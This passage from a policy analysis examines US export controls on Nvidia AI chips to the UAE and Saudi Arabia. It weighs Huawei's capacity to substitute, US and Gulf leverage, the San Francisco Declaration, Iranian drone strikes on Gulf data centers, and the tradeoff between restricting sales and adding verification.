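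Future projects are worth far more. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) estimates that one gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, which would cost $20 billion. How much of this Nvidia would lose depends on whether chips or data centers with power are scarcer in the rest of the world. If chips are scarcer, a server barred from Riyadh goes to Texas instead, and Nvidia loses almost nothing. If data centers with power are scarcer, some of those chips might have no other buyer for a while.

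### Could Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Chinese chips could replace US chips in a small Gulf order, but not in a gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. These are much weaker than Nvidia's, so their combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's output that year.

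One GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s by TPP (60,000 ÷ 15,824). The table uses this ratio and Soliman's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

| Gulf purchase | GB300 chips | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with Huawei's whole 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's 2025 authorization | 35,000 | 133,000 | 15% |
| Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW in Abu Dhabi | 500,000 | 1.9 million | 2.2 times |
| Saudi, Emirati and Qatari plans, low estimate (8 GW) | 4 million | 15 million | 17 times |

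Just Security's estimate for the 2025 licenses implies a lower figure, 350,000 chips per gigawatt. At that rate, Stargate UAE would still need about 1.5 times Huawei's output. The plans in the last row stretch over several years, and Huawei's production will grow in that time, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can build.

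Huawei's chips are more competitive for generating text, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A Gulf government that only wanted to run finished models for its own ministries could manage with Chinese hardware.

Such a sale would also worsen the chip shortage among Huawei's customers in China, because Huawei would have to ship about 260,000 Ascend 950s to match 35,000 GB300s. For Washington, a Huawei cluster in Riyadh would mean less American influence there but also less computing power for Chinese developers.

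### Did earlier restrictions push Gulf companies toward China?

The best-known case suggests that export controls can move Gulf companies away from China. G42 dropped Chinese suppliers and sold Chinese investments while it was seeking American chips that it could not import without a license. CSIS attributes the divestment to American pressure.

In 2025, Huawei approached possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about buying its older Ascend 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that July. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently struck deals for well over a million American chips. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reported that interest in the UAE was limited and that no deals had been finalized. Huawei also offered remote use of a better system in China because it could not spare the hardware for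 export.

Neither case shows what a ban would do. G42 changed suppliers because it expected American chips in return, and Huawei made its offer two months after President Trump promised the Gulf plenty of them. Buyers who no longer expected an American license might well have taken a few thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence supports strict conditions that a buyer can meet, but the effect of a ban is largely unknown.

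Easier access to American chips hasn't driven Chinese companies out of the Gulf, either. In September 2026, two months after the UAE's upgrade, Alibaba Cloud announced plans to expand its data centers there. That month, Lenovo unveiled its first Saudi-made laptop, produced at a factory it built in a $2 billion partnership with a subsidiary of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. American companies may supply the Gulf's most powerful AI clusters while Chinese companies sell much of the region's other technology.

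### Does dependence give Washington leverage without licenses?

Washington has some leverage because Gulf operators have to keep buying newer chips, but that leverage is awkward to use against buyers that don't need licenses. Commerce can delay a single Saudi order over a missing customer report. With G42, the obvious threat is to take it off the approved list. That is a severe penalty for a paperwork failure, and Emirati officials may doubt that Washington would impose it on a wartime partner.

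The Gulf states also have leverage. CSIS describes the US-Gulf relationship as "asymmetric interdependence", in which American companies rely on Gulf energy and capital to grow quickly. MGX, the Emirati investment firm, holds stakes in or has helped fund OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. A serious dispute over chips could make it harder for American developers to raise their next funding round.

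Two arguments for selling also conflict. Supplying the Gulf states with American chips gives Washington little leverage if they could easily turn to Beijing, but if they cannot easily do so, restrictions are unlikely to drive them there. The production figures suggest they cannot, at least for large clusters and until about 2030. American leverage is therefore stronger than Soliman's warning about Beijing suggests, provided that Washington keeps a practical way to use it.

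### What did the turmoil and the new rule do to Gulf projects?

By early December 2026, no Gulf project was publicly known to have collapsed because of the Nvidia scandal or the November rule. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) quoted Soliman as saying that the G42 and Humain deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive Jensen Huang's departure, though with less momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a critic of the UAE's upgrade, expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, pay more attention to end-use checks and announce fewer new deals. Both spoke before Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. His return removed much of the concern about lost personal ties, but the scrutiny in Washington remained.

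The investment figures are weak evidence of the scandal's effect. Nvidia's record quarter ended before the first reports about Huang. The consultancy Global SWF estimated that the portfolio of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, may have lost $17.5 billion, but it measured from the start of a wider fall in AI shares, which began before those reports. Gulf funds such as Mubadala seem to own relatively little Nvidia stock directly, so their returns depend more on the whole industry than on one chief executive.

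The rule's direct effect could be narrow, as Humain's newest project shows. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 chips, using up to 84 megawatts, starting before the end of the year. An unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The end-use control would affect the project only if Humain rented a large part of the remaining 34 megawatts to Chinese companies.

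Slower licensing would hurt Saudi Arabia more. Elon Musk's xAI and Humain plan a 500-megawatt data center there. At Soliman's ratio, it would need about 250,000 chips, all requiring licenses, which is seven times what Commerce authorized for Humain in 2025. Hancock reports that Gulf governments' more immediate worry is that Washington will become reluctant to approve such orders. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are also likely to examine the Gulf deals more closely.

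### What does the San Francisco Declaration commit its signers to?

The San Francisco Declaration, an AI pact that Israel, the UAE and Qatar signed on November 15, 2026, commits them to general cooperation on security but not to any particular check on who uses American chips. The pact is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The other signers are the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

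According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signers agree on two classes of assets to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems, and the signers warn of "hostile control" of these assets and exposure of the data that passes through them. They call for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

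This language could cover the Chinese network equipment and contractors that concern Dent. But each government decides its own national policies, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the document imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Published accounts mention no audits, customer reports or deadlines. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean recounts criticism that the wider initiative is non-binding and unfocused, though he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

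Signing guarantees a country little. Four days after Singapore signed, the November rule took effect and listed it among five countries with a high risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia, the Gulf's other large chip buyer, did not sign.

### How do the Iranian attacks change the value of building there?

Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a third in Bahrain was damaged by a strike close to it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that the strikes significantly disrupted financial, business and consumer services across the region.

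Soliman had argued days earlier that the United States could benefit from Gulf computing "without needing to defend it" as it once defended oil facilities. He reasoned that operators can move work elsewhere and that the Gulf's capacity would be spread over many sites. The attacks weakened both points. Amazon's servers in Bahrain were still down in July, and at least half of the planned 8 to 10 GW is meant for a single campus in Abu Dhabi. In May, Soliman called for defense arrangements, possibly with the United States, that give data centers the same priority as energy facilities.

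He also cited figures showing that Gulf defenses stopped about 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of 5,208 drones through May 6, and concluded that defending data centers was "eminently feasible". The other 403 missiles and drones reached a target. The interception rates are impressive for a whole country, but a single building would still be vulnerable to repeated attacks. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 at one data center has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of hitting it at least once.

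Investors haven't abandoned the region. Brookfield, a large asset manager, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund would go ahead. Ruth Berry, an Nvidia executive, said in October that the company's plans in the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so. American cloud companies were mostly silent in the spring, and some were waiting. *Iranian Attacks on GCC Data Centers Put Tech Infrastructure Investment Risks* (Patel 2026) found that insurers and foreign investors were reassessing the danger.

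The war therefore reduces what the United States would lose by selling fewer chips, because a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is worth less if it needs air defenses and a backup elsewhere. It doesn't affect whether a Chinese company can rent the chips that survive. It could make checking harder, since servers without power can't respond to a location check and operators could use a bombed building to explain missing servers. Investors told Semafor they expected the UAE to keep building, but perhaps partly in other countries (*The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, 2026). The November rule's end-use control would apply in those countries too.

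### Selling less or checking more

The objections to tighter controls apply mainly to measures that reduce sales: a ban, a cap on chips, or a presumption of denial that buyers cannot realistically overcome. These measures would give up revenue and Gulf capital, and they would weaken buyers' reason to keep Chinese suppliers out of their data centers. They would also do the most to limit the harm if a Gulf operator turned out to be untrustworthy, because the operator would have fewer chips, or none, to rent out.

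Customer reports, usage records, outside audits and limits on Chinese contractors would mainly add verification. An operator that passes could still buy as many chips as before, so warnings that the US would lose Gulf energy and markets, or that Gulf states would turn to Beijing, are weak arguments against these measures. But audits cost money, customers want confidentiality, and a government building its own AI industry may resent American inspectors. Operators would also lose some Chinese business, which the measures are partly meant to reduce.

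Soliman's own recommendations are compatible with this approach. In his January memo, he urged Commerce to publish the security requirements it had attached to the 2025 chip sales so that every buyer would know the standard. Those requirements covered buildings, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. He also wanted a fixed timeline for delivery after approval.

As his concern about timing suggests, verification can become a restriction if it takes too long. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A Blackwell order that spends a year in review could arrive when competitors are already installing much better chips. Commerce could avoid most of this delay by checking buildings during construction and customers after the chips arrive, and by holding back later shipments if an operator fails. To do this with G42, Commerce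 would first have to attach conditions to the company's approved status.
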